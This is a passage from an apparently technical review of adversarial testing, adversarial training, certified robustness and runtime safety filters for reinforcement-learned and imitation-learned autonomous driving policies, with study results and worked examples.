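They run every recorded scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and the simulator stores the path of the tested car. A prediction model trained on real traffic then suggests 32 paths that one nearby vehicle could plausibly have taken, and each path gets a score:

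score = p × c^w₁ × e^(−w₂J), with c = γ^(t − 1)

Here p is the probability the prediction model gives the path, t is the time step at which the path would hit the tested car's stored path, and J measures how jerky the candidate path is. The factor γ is below 1, so earlier collisions score higher. In the second run, the vehicle takes the path with the highest score.

With γ = 0.9 and both weights equal to 1, a fairly natural lane change with a probability of 10%, a collision at step 11 and a jerkiness of 0.2 scores 0.029. A wild swerve with a probability of 2%, a collision at step 3 and a jerkiness of 0.8 scores 0.007, so the lane change ranks higher even though the swerve would hit the car much sooner. In the second run, the other vehicle follows its new path whatever the tested car does, but the tested car can still get out of the way.

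ReGentS, published by Yin and colleagues in 2024, adjusts the recorded path of a car, cyclist or pedestrian until it leads to a conflict with the tested car. Such adjustments can produce unrealistic swinging turns and rear-end collisions that the tested car can't avoid, and ReGentS includes ways to prevent both. Geng and colleagues' method favours smooth and likely paths, but doesn't check whether the tested car could have avoided the conflict.

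Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two driving models trained to imitate human drivers, in 500 recorded scenes. The test was closed-loop, and an image generator turned the simulated traffic into camera images for the models.

| | UniAD, recorded traffic | UniAD, adversarial traffic | VAD, recorded traffic | VAD, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
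| Average share of route covered | 90.5% | 67.9% | 84.8% | 64.8% |
| No-collision score (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Progress score (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

When a single vehicle took a different path, VAD completed about half as many scenes, and the other model completed fewer than half as many. The progress score, which measures how well the car keeps moving while a run lasts, hardly changed, so the cars seem to have covered less of their routes because crashes ended the runs, not because they froze. Their scores for staying on the road didn't fall either.

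The exact figures are uncertain because the images were generated. UniAD's object detection scored 37.9 on real photographs and 18.5 on generated versions of the same scenes, so the models were driving with much less accurate detection than usual. This affects the results in both ordinary and adversarial traffic, and the adversarial vehicle must account for most of the difference between them. But a model with poor detection may have more trouble with a car that suddenly cuts in than with ordinary traffic. Geng and colleagues conclude from one example that the adversarial vehicle caused the failure and image quality didn't, but one example isn't enough to support that conclusion.

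### A reinforcement-learned policy in recorded traffic

V-Max, the research framework from Charraut and colleagues, provides some evidence on a policy trained with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy received a processed description of the scene, so poor images could not mislead it. In replayed traffic, it completed 97.4% of scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light.

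In one robustness test, the researchers disturbed the car's path at random during the first second of each scene. They ran the same test on PDM, a planner with hand-written rules, and on a policy trained by imitation.

| | Normal start | Disturbed start |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Hand-written rules (PDM) | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Imitation | 84.6% | 35.2% |

The imitation policy, which had few examples of recovery to learn from, failed in almost two thirds of the scenes. The reinforcement-learned policy failed far less often, but its failure rate still rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. With only 294 scenes, its decline and the rule-based planner's are too close to rank. Charraut and colleagues spent most of their tuning effort on SAC, which may have widened its lead over imitation. The disturbance was random, so the test doesn't measure the effect of a deliberately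 chosen one.

The framework includes ReGentS for that purpose, but the paper shows only one example, in which another vehicle swerves towards the tested car. The car avoids it by moving aside, then returns to the middle of its lane. The researchers left a full test to later work because the method doesn't suit most of the recorded scenes, such as those in which the car waits at a red light or has no one nearby. One example is too few to compare with the 500 scenes for UniAD and VAD.

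Counting only at-fault collisions also changes the comparison in ordinary replayed traffic. The rule-based planner collided in 4.7% of scenes and the SAC policy in 1.7%, but they were at fault in only 1.1% and 1.2%. Most of the planner's collisions were of a kind the benchmark excuses, such as a replayed car hitting it from behind. The imitating policy, which made the least progress, collided in 13.1% of scenes and was at fault in 4.5%. If a test counts only at-fault crashes, an agent that drives too slowly or stops for no reason can cause other cars to hit it and still score well.

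## Does training against an adversary help?

Adversarial training can help a great deal in the simulated left turn. At a perturbation bound of 0.05, an ordinary PPO policy collided in 87% of attacked runs, while the best adversarially trained policy collided in about 4%. That policy also drove more slowly than the others, even when it wasn't under attack. But training against a badly designed adversary can leave an agent worse off than training without one, as researchers found in an early test on a simulated car.

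### Two players with opposite rewards

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which treats training as a game between two policies. One is the agent, and the other is an adversary that disturbs it. The agent trains for a few updates while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then the adversary trains while the agent's policy stays fixed, and so on in turn. The game is zero-sum, which means that the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses:

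r_adv = −r

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) tested adversarial training on an empty three-lane road. The simulated car started in the middle lane at 10 m/s and had 10 seconds to reach a randomly chosen lane and stay in it. The adversary attacked the car's actuators rather than its observations, and could change each acceleration and steering command by up to 20% of the maximum. Because there was no other traffic, a "collision" meant leaving the road.

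In zero-sum training, the adversary's best choice was almost always the strongest disturbance permitted, so it became predictable and the agent learned to cope with little besides the strongest disturbances. Some agents became too cautious, and others failed so badly early in training that they never recovered.

Ma and colleagues then added a bonus of 3 points per step to the adversary's reward for each of its two disturbances that stayed below the limit. They reasoned that a weak agent does badly under any disturbance, so the adversary would start with smaller disturbances to collect the bonus and go up to the limit only once the agent had improved.

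The published numbers suggest that the adversary also gives the agent more practice at recovering, because it usually scores more by keeping the car in difficulty than by crashing it. The agent can get at most 3.5 points per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gets at least 2.5 points for every step the car stays on the road. Forcing the car off the road gives the adversary 5 points plus any bonus for that step, but it also ends the run.

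The researchers also tried fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of its latest policy. Only the combination of this method and the new reward worked well. The resulting policy never left the road, even under an adversary trained specifically against it. It was also safer than the ordinary policy when the researchers changed the car's steering response or the distance between its axles, though it earned slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one.

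### Why a zero-sum adversary may settle for a slow car

In the left turn, most of the agent's reward comes from speed. Suppose a car would normally hold 12 m/s for all 30 steps. If an adversary brings it to a standstill after five steps, its return is about 3.9, compared with about 11.7 if the adversary instead causes a crash at step 17. A zero-sum adversary would gain almost 8 points more from the standstill, so the agent would get plenty of practice with false readings that make it brake, but little with those that send it into oncoming traffic.

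Many driving rewards also include terms for comfort or fuel use, which give the adversary even more ways to lower the reward without causing a collision. Fan et al. and Wei et al. therefore use a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. This lets them reward the adversary only for collisions.

This concentrates training on the most serious failures, but the agent never trains against an adversary that is trying to stop it, and neither study tests the finished policy against one. A high success rate in these studies therefore doesn't show that the agent would still reach its destination if someone tried to stop it.

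### Training under attack at every step

Fan and colleagues call their method IGCARL, for intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning. The adversary is a SAC policy that picks a harmful acceleration at every step. The targeted gradient attack described earlier then finds a false observation that pushes the agent towards that acceleration. Because the adversary learns over whole runs, it can combine several small errors that are harmless individually.

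The agent maximises its usual return under two constraints:

C1: E[ Q_adv(o, a) ] ≤ 0.01

C2: E[ ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖² ] ≤ 0.01

C1 applies to clean observations and steers the agent away from actions that are dangerous in the real situation, because an agent that trains only under attack may start to treat true readings as false. Q_adv is the adversary's critic, which estimates how likely each acceleration is to end in a collision. C2 keeps the agent's action under a false observation o′ close to its action under the true one, o. In the researchers' example, a shift from −5 to −6 m/s² is acceptable, but a switch from braking to accelerating is not. If accelerations are scaled from −1 to 1, the limit in C2 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.76 m/s².

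Both limits apply to averages, and training enforces them with penalties. A penalty's weight grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks once it complies. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. The trained policy still collided in 12.8% of attacked runs at ε = 0.05.

The comparison includes three ordinary policies, two policies with safety measures but no defence against attacks (SAC-Lag and FNI), and DARRL, which was trained against an adversary that looks only one step ahead. The table gives their success rates.

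| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| TD3 | 74.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| SAC-Lag | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| FNI | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

Adversarial training brought no advantage at the smallest bound, where ordinary SAC did best. At a bound of 0.05, every policy trained without an adversary failed in at least 93% of runs, while IGCARL succeeded in 87%. That was 19 percentage points higher than DARRL, a relative gain of 27.9%. The safety measures in SAC-Lag and FNI gave almost no protection at that bound, probably because a policy can only avoid dangers that appear in its observations.

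Both adversarially trained policies did better under a bound of 0.05 than under 0.03. This is odd, because an adversary with the larger bound can use every false observation available under the smaller one. If the researchers trained a separate policy for each bound, the two results describe different policies. If they used the same policy throughout, the adversary at 0.05 failed to find more damaging attacks that the bound allowed.

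IGCARL's robustness cost little speed. Without an attack, the policy averaged 12.57 m/s, about 4% less than PPO's 13.05.

### Five attacks per run

If the adversary attacks at every step, the agent also rarely receives a true observation during training, although most real driving involves no attack. Wei and colleagues' method, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), limits the adversary to five of the 30 steps.

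As in *Less is More*, the adversary learns both when to attack and which acceleration to aim for. These decisions need separate training because the target acceleration has no effect unless the adversary attacks. If the adversary doesn't attack at step 8 and the car crashes at step 12, the target it chose at step 8 didn't contribute to the crash. The training algorithm therefore uses only the steps with an attack to update the part of the policy that chooses the target.

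The limit of five attacks in 30 steps leaves the agent few attacked steps to learn from. SAC learns from small random batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. On average, a batch of 64 would contain at most about 11 attacked steps. CARRL keeps attacked and clean steps in separate buffers and draws 32 from each, so the agent trains on equal numbers of each.

The agent again maximises its return under the consistency constraint described earlier, which limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence to 0.1. The average covers only attacked steps, because on clean steps the agent receives the true observation and the divergence is zero. If the average covered all steps, a 30-step run with five attacks would meet the limit even with an average divergence of 0.6 on the attacked steps.

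Wei and colleagues tested CARRL and the same six other policies against an adversary with five attacks per run. The table gives success rates and the average speed without an attack.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% | 12.97 m/s |
| SAC | 89.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% | 9.2% | 12.81 m/s |
| TD3 | 87.3% | 42.3% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 12.76 m/s |
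| SAC-Lag | 96.3% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% | 12.68 m/s |
| FNI | 100% | 43.7% | 23.3% | 12.7% | 12.62 m/s |
| DARRL | 81.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 34.8% | 12.73 m/s |
| CARRL | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% | 10.98 m/s |

CARRL's lead is large at every bound, although DARRL was weaker here than in the IGCARL study, failing in 18% of runs even without an attack. All of CARRL's failures in the table were collisions, so these attacks never left it stuck. Its results also varied little between independently trained copies, whereas DARRL's success rate at 0.05 had a spread of 24 points. However, CARRL's success rate hardly changed between 0.03 and 0.05, then fell by more than a third at 0.07.

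To test the value of the five-attack limit, Wei and colleagues trained a variant of CARRL against an adversary that could attack at every step. The variant collided more often and arrived less often than CARRL, both without an attack and under five attacks per run. According to the researchers, it drove too aggressively because it had seen too little clean traffic to learn normal driving.

When the researchers tested both policies under attack at every step, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than the variant's, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. CARRL must therefore have had more runs in which the car neither crashed nor completed the turn, about 33 points more if both figures are percentage points. Much of the reduction in collisions may come from these runs, although Wei and colleagues present the result as evidence of general robustness.

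### Is the slower driving caution or lost performance?

Without an attack, CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97 m/s, which adds about 1.4 seconds over 100 metres. A car braking at the left-turn limit of 7.6 m/s² stops in 7.9 m from CARRL's average speed, compared with 11.1 m from PPO's. Wei and colleagues call the slower driving a justified trade-off for safety.

CARRL's slower pace had no measured benefit in clean runs, since PPO and FNI also completed every turn. CARRL drove at nearly the same speed whether or not it was under attack, averaging between 10.85 and 11.28 m/s in every condition. It doesn't appear to slow down in response to suspicious readings, so the protection makes every trip slower, even without an attack.

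Whether CARRL's slower driving is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one crash is as bad as ten hours of delay. At ε = 0.05, CARRL avoids about 83 collisions in every 100 attacked turns compared with PPO. If each clean turn takes 1.4 seconds longer, CARRL is the better choice once an adversary attacks more than about one turn in 21,000. If a crash is far worse than ten hours of delay, CARRL is worthwhile for even rarer attacks.

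CARRL's success could also come mainly from driving slowly, which gives a car more time to correct a mistake. The results for SAC-Lag suggest that speed isn't the whole explanation. Under attack at ε = 0.07, SAC-Lag averaged 11.42 m/s and CARRL 11.28 m/s, but SAC-Lag collided in 61% of runs and CARRL in 39%. This is weak evidence, because a run's average speed doesn't show how fast the car was going as it entered the oncoming lane. A better test, which the study doesn't include, would limit an ordinary policy to 11 m/s and attack it in the same way.

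IGCARL lost much less speed and still withstood most attacks. The two methods faced different adversaries, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but IGCARL's results suggest that a car can be made robust without losing 15% of its speed.

### How impossible scenarios can teach timidity

An adversary that controls another car can create situations in which anything the agent does ends in a crash. The agent can't learn how to steer or brake from such a crash, because no action would have prevented it. But it may still learn to stay out of traffic altogether.

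Suppose an agent at a junction earns 10 points for crossing, loses 90 for a crash and gets nothing for waiting. In some share u of the training runs, a car that the agent can't detect in time will hit it if it goes. The agent can't tell these runs from the others, so crossing earns on average

10 × (1 − u) − 90 × u = 10 − 100u

Once a safe crossing is impossible in more than 10% of runs, the agent earns more reward by never crossing, so it learns to wait even at junctions it could easily cross.

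Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, therefore train their adversary to create only solvable scenarios, defined as those that at least one policy could drive through safely. Because nobody can try every possible policy, their method, AlignADV, uses a single rule-based driver as a stand-in. A scenario counts as solvable if this driver avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of the route.

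The stand-in driver knows in advance where every other car will go. It brakes if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates away from a threat behind if the road ahead is clear. A scenario it can solve may still be impossible for an agent that doesn't know the future. The check can also reject scenarios a good driver could handle, because the stand-in follows its lane and never swerves.

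For each recorded scene, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for another vehicle, and the rule-based driver tries to handle each one. Training then makes the model propose solvable paths more often and unsolvable ones less often. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The remaining conflicts were about as dangerous as before, and the minimum time to collision averaged 0.58 seconds.

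Only about 4% of the paths were unsolvable, but an adversary that always picks the most dangerous of 32 paths will probably pick an unsolvable one more than 4% of the time.

AlignADV also gives the agent more practice in scenarios where it is likely to fail. A second network predicts the agent's chance of success in each scenario, and one with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up eight times as often as one with 90%. Without the solvability check, this could do harm, because the agent always fails in impossible scenarios and would keep getting more of them.

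Mei and colleagues trained TD3 policies on 382 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on 98 others, in closed loop in the MetaDrive simulator. As the adversary they used CAT, the method described earlier for altering recorded traffic, without checking that the altered scenes were solvable.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route covered, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route covered, adversarial traffic |
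|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable scenarios | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| AlignADV (solvable scenarios, chosen by predicted failure) | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

Each step improved both safety and progress, so the policies didn't avoid crashes by stopping. AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%. The solvability check alone made only a small difference. In recorded traffic, it lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points, less than the spread between training runs.

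The results give little direct support to the idea that impossible scenarios make agents timid. A timid policy should make less progress, but the policy trained with CAT covered slightly more of its route than the one trained on recorded traffic alone. Crashes also cut routes short, so the CAT policy could still be somewhat timid. Average speeds, or the progress of runs without a crash, would have shown this more clearly.

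### Keeping part of the reward within reach

A solvability check accepts or rejects a whole scenario, even though the same disturbance can be harmless at one moment and impossible to overcome at the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. An attack that removes nearly all of the agent's information makes the crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains, but in an open field the agent can recover from the same attack.

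They therefore adjust the strength of the attack at every step so that the agent can still earn a set share, α, of what is at stake:

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α × (Q_clean − Q_worst)

Q_clean is the best return the agent could achieve without an attack, Q_worst is the best it could achieve under the strongest permitted attack, and Q_attacked is the best it could achieve under the attack it faces. If Q_clean for a left turn is 20.8 points and Q_worst is 4, an α of 0.6 requires Q_attacked to be at least 14.1. An α of 1 permits only attacks that don't reduce the best return the agent could achieve, while an α of 0 permits any attack within the bound.

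In a small grid world with a goal and some dangerous squares, a standard method that plans for the worst case at every step made the agent so pessimistic that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal and still accounted for possible disturbances.

In larger tasks, nobody knows these best possible returns, so Schott and colleagues train a critic to estimate them for different attack strengths. The adversary uses these estimates to find the strongest attack that should leave the agent enough reward. It mostly stays below that strength but occasionally attacks harder. Because the limits depend on estimates, some attacks may still leave the agent too little reward.

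The main experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, and perturbed only its observations. Policies trained with an α between 0.3 and 0.7 were the most robust, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at one constant attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Policies trained at random strengths were more broadly robust, but they earned less reward than the one trained with α = 0.6, with or without an attack. The idea should suit driving, where a false reading is more dangerous in the middle of a junction than on an empty approach road, but these experiments didn't test it in driving.

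### How much of the training should be adversarial?

CARRL draws half of each batch from attacked steps. A mixture also worked best in experiments on end-to-end driving models, although those models learned by imitation. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) inserted dangerous vehicles into recorded street scenes and calculated a safe path for the tested car to imitate. It then trained three existing models further with different shares of this data.

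Their scenario generator also checks that the tested car has a way out. In an experiment on 50 scenes, it found no escape in 15% of the conflicts when the search had considered only the inserted vehicle, because the road edge or other traffic blocked the way. Including the whole scene in the search reduced this to 1%.

The table gives the models' closed-loop scores. Each score is the share of the route the model covered multiplied by a measure of safety and comfort. Higher scores are better.

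| Share of adversarial data | UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| 75% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

In closed-loop testing, UniAD scored highest with 25% adversarial data and the other two models with 50%. In the open-loop test on adversarial scenes, all three models planned the fewest collisions after training with 100% adversarial data. UniAD's collision rate fell to 16.9%, from 19.3% with no adversarial data. A developer who relied on the open-loop test would have chosen 100%, although UniAD's closed-loop score was lower with 100% than with none.

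The "100%" data also included some ordinary scenes, because the generator produced dangerous versions of only 549 of the 700 training scenes. The true shares of dangerous scenes are therefore about a fifth lower than labeled.

With 100% adversarial data, UniAD collided more but did not become timid. It covered 54% of its route, compared with 46% for the version trained without any, but its no-collision score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the left-turn policy trained under constant attack became too aggressive.

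The closed-loop test used only ten scenes, and Xie and colleagues trained each version once. UniAD's score dropped sharply at 75% and partly recovered at 100%, so chance may account for some of the differences. The results don't establish 25% or 50% as the right share for any other system, especially one trained by reinforcement learning.

### Self-play without a designed adversary

Another approach is to train on a large amount of varied traffic, without an adversary. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using a simulator called Gigaflow. Copies of one policy learned by driving among each other for 1.6 billion km, without recordings of human drivers. The simulator generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

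The finished policy beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, including tests with recorded human traffic. In long simulated drives, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

Self-play, in which copies of the policy drive the other cars, avoids some of the problems of a designed adversary. Every copy drives badly at first, so the policy meets reckless drivers early in training, and the traffic improves as the policy does. Each copy also loses reward when it crashes, so it gains nothing by forcing another into an impossible situation.

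For the same reason, no copy searches for the others' weaknesses. The policy may hardly ever meet a dangerous sequence of moves in ordinary self-play, while an adversary trained to cause crashes could produce it repeatedly. In the highway study described earlier, adding one such driver made crashes blamed on the tested car 11 to 23 times as frequent. Self-play also changes only the traffic, so it doesn't prepare a policy for false observations.

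Neither the benchmarks nor the long drives tested Gigaflow's policy against a deliberate adversary. The 17.5-year figure therefore measures reliability in simulated traffic, so it can't be compared with CARRL's success rates under attack. To compare the two approaches, researchers could keep the self-play policy fixed, train an adversary against it, and count the crashes and the runs in which the car never arrives.

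## Can robustness be proved or enforced while driving?

Attacks can expose a policy's failures but can't prove that it is safe. A certificate is a proved bound on how badly the policy can do under any perturbation within a stated limit, including those nobody has tried. If the success rate is 87% under the strongest known attack and a certificate guarantees at least 60%, the true worst-case rate is between 60% and 87%.

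A certificate covers only perturbations within its limit. If that limit is a 5 m error in reported distances, the certificate doesn't cover a 6 m error, or a driver whose behavior falls outside the proof's assumptions. It also guarantees only the quantity it bounds, which may not be the one that matters. The digit classifier, for example, provably kept its answer even when that answer had become wrong.

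### Certifying one decision

Randomised smoothing came from image classification, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted it to agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value. At each step, the agent makes many copies of its observation and adds different random noise to each. It then calculates the Q-values for every copy, averages them, and takes the action with the highest average. These averages can change only gradually as the observation changes, so there is a radius within which no perturbation can change the action:

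r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A perturbation's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs.

Suppose a simplified left-turn agent can only wait or go, and receives distances as fractions of 200 m. The noise has a σ of 0.05, or 10 m, and the averages are 0.7 for waiting and 0.3 for going. The radius is then 0.025 × (0.524 + 0.524), or about 0.026. An adversary that changes a single distance can't make the agent go unless it falsifies that distance by more than 5.2 m. If it changes all 26 inputs equally, the guarantee covers only about 0.005 per input, or 1 m. The attacks in the left-turn studies had bounds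 of up to 0.05 and 0.07, at least ten times the per-input guarantee.

Adding more noise doesn't necessarily help, because it also brings the averages for different actions closer together. In 2021, averaging over 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds, during which a car at 12 m/s would travel 24 to 108 m. A driving agent could use fewer copies, but its averages would be less certain and its guaranteed radius smaller.

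A small radius doesn't always mean danger. In the video game Pong, the CROP study found small radii while the ball was flying away from the agent's paddle, when the agent's choice of action hardly mattered.

CROP can also bound the return of a whole run. It works out which actions an adversary could force at each step, follows every resulting sequence, and reports the lowest return. This search took up to five days and assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true in traffic. The study tested CROP on Pong, Freeway, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a highway simulator, which was the only driving task. On the highway, no attack pushed the reward below the certified bound. With strong smoothing, however, the reward under attack stayed far above the bound for RADIAL and one other training method, so either stronger attacks exist or the bounds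 were too pessimistic.

### Certifying a whole run

An agent can change some of its actions under attack and still arrive safely. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the outcome of the run instead of each action. Their agent adds random noise to every observation once and then acts on it as usual. If a run succeeds with probability p without an adversary, then under any attack it succeeds with a probability of at least

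Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

B is the adversary's budget for the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all steps. The adversary may watch the run and decide as it goes when to use it. This made the proof harder than for images, because each perturbation can depend on the effects of earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues prove that the worst-case adversary uses the whole budget at the first step.

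Suppose a left-turn agent with a σ of 0.1 arrives without a collision in 95% of runs. Changing all 26 inputs by 0.01 at five steps takes a budget of 0.01 × √26 × √5, or 0.114. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and subtracting 1.14 leaves 0.505, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. Other attacks give these guarantees:

| Attacked steps | Change per input | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 (2 m) | 87% |
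| 5 | 0.01 (2 m) | 69% |
| 30 | 0.01 (2 m) | 13% |
| 5 | 0.05 (10 m) | under 0.01% |

The guarantee is almost worthless at the perturbation bounds used in the left-turn studies. Even the 69% figure generously assumes that the policy completes 95% of turns with a σ of 0.1. That σ means 20 m of noise in the distances, and few policies would complete that many turns with such noisy readings.

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, Freeway, a single round of Pong, and Mountain Car, none of which is road driving. In Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under an actual attack. But the guarantees didn't hold up over a full game of Pong, and the researchers also prove that their formula can't be improved without assuming more about the task. A useful guarantee for a long drive would have to include assumptions about how traffic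 behaves.

The same calculation can also start from a required success rate and find the largest budget the adversary can have. In the example, guaranteeing an 80% success rate requires a budget of no more than 0.08. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies this kind of problem for a fixed policy, namely how far its observations can deviate before the policy's value falls below a required level.

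### A bound on return is not a bound on crashes

The smoothing formula works for any yes-or-no outcome. If success means arriving in time without a collision, the formula gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid objective.

A lower bound on return doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid a crash or complete a turn. Suppose a certificate guarantees the left-turn agent a return of at least 10. A car that drives at 12 m/s and crashes at step 17 earns about 11.7, and one that drives at the same speed for 15 steps and then stops for good earns about 11.2. A policy that failed in either way on every run would satisfy the certificate. A certificate that limits the collision rate to 1% doesn't guarantee that the car will complete the turn either, since a parked car would satisfy it.

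Averages also hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad runs more weight:

U = (1/β) × ln E[ e^(βR) ], with β < 0

R is the return of a run, and a more negative β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one policy earns 0.78 in every run, while another earns 0 in 20% of runs and 1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.8, but at β = −0.6 it scores 0.75, below the first policy's 0.78.

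Li and colleagues found that policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, even when the bounds measured the ordinary average, but too much risk aversion lowered them again. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The other tasks were CartPole and deciding when to repair a machine, so none involved driving. The repair problem helps explain the pattern. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, which makes a slightly false reading less likely to change its decision, but an extremely cautious policy wastes money on repairs. The equivalent in traffic would be an agent that waits for such wide gaps that it rarely turns.

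The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. This may matter less than it seems, because the worst case in the policy-smoothing proof also puts the whole attack at the first step. The larger problem for driving is that U still measures return. It gives more weight to low-return runs, but whether those are the runs with crashes depends on the reward function.

### Passing every possible reading through the network

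Smoothing uses a random sample of readings, whereas *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) calculates what happens to all permitted readings together. The method starts with a box that contains every observation within ε of the true one and passes it through the network layer by layer. The resulting set contains every action an adversary could cause, but it may also contain some impossible actions, because calculating the exact set would take too long.

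The made-up policy with two inputs, 10x − 5y + 1.5, illustrates the effect. Its output at the true reading was −0.5, and false readings within an ε of 0.05 could shift it by 0.75 either way, so the set of possible outputs runs from −1.25 to +0.25 and includes acceleration. Training penalises large sets, so it might halve both weights and adjust the constant to keep the output at −0.5. The set would then run from −0.875 to −0.125, and the car would brake for any false readings within ε. But it would also respond only half as strongly to real changes in the gap or speed.

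To certify a whole run, the researchers also need a model of how the system moves. They calculate every state the system could reach at each step, and the proof succeeds if this set never touches an obstacle. If the set also ends entirely inside the goal, they have proved that the system will get there.

The tasks were steering past an obstacle, balancing a pendulum, and flying a quadrotor in one or two dimensions. None is a driving task, and the networks had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. Agents given set-based training could be verified for perturbations up to nine times larger than agents given standard training. Agents trained against specific attacks withstood those attacks better, but their proved worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary agents. On the obstacle task, one verification program took 423 seconds for the ordinary agent and 2 seconds for the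 set-based one.

Wendl and colleagues report that their most robust quadrotor reached its goal more slowly than the others. They note that current tools can't verify tasks with more complicated physics, such as a simulated hopping robot, and that a proof about a model may not hold for the real machine. For traffic, the model would have to include other drivers. If it allowed them to do anything physically possible, the set of reachable states would soon cover the whole junction, much as the pedestrians' circles covered the square in the freezing robot problem.

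### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that the filter can protect any policy because it examines only the proposed action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) presents run-time protection for drones with poor satellite positioning, either alongside robust training or in place of it.

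Many filters use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between the controller and a worst-case disturbance. Each state x gets a value:

V(x) = min( c(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) )

Here c(x) is the current safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, u is the control action, d is the disturbance, and x′ is the next state. If V is at least zero, the controller can stay safe against every disturbance that the model allows. The filter allows an action if V will still be at least zero after the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

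Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s, 8 m behind a stationary vehicle. The filter assumes that the brakes may deliver only 6 m/s², so the car needs 5.3 m to stop. The policy proposes accelerating at 5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. The car would then be 4.4 m from the other vehicle and travelling at 10 m/s, and it would need 8.3 m to stop, so the filter makes it brake instead.

However, the filter can fail along with the policy if an adversary falsifies the distance, because it allows for weak brakes but not for a false distance. If the true distance is 8 m but the reading is 18 m, the filter calculates that the car will have 14.4 m left after accelerating, which is plenty, and approves the action that causes the crash. The GPS rule that overruled the steering attacks avoided this problem because the adversary's patches couldn't change the GPS signal.

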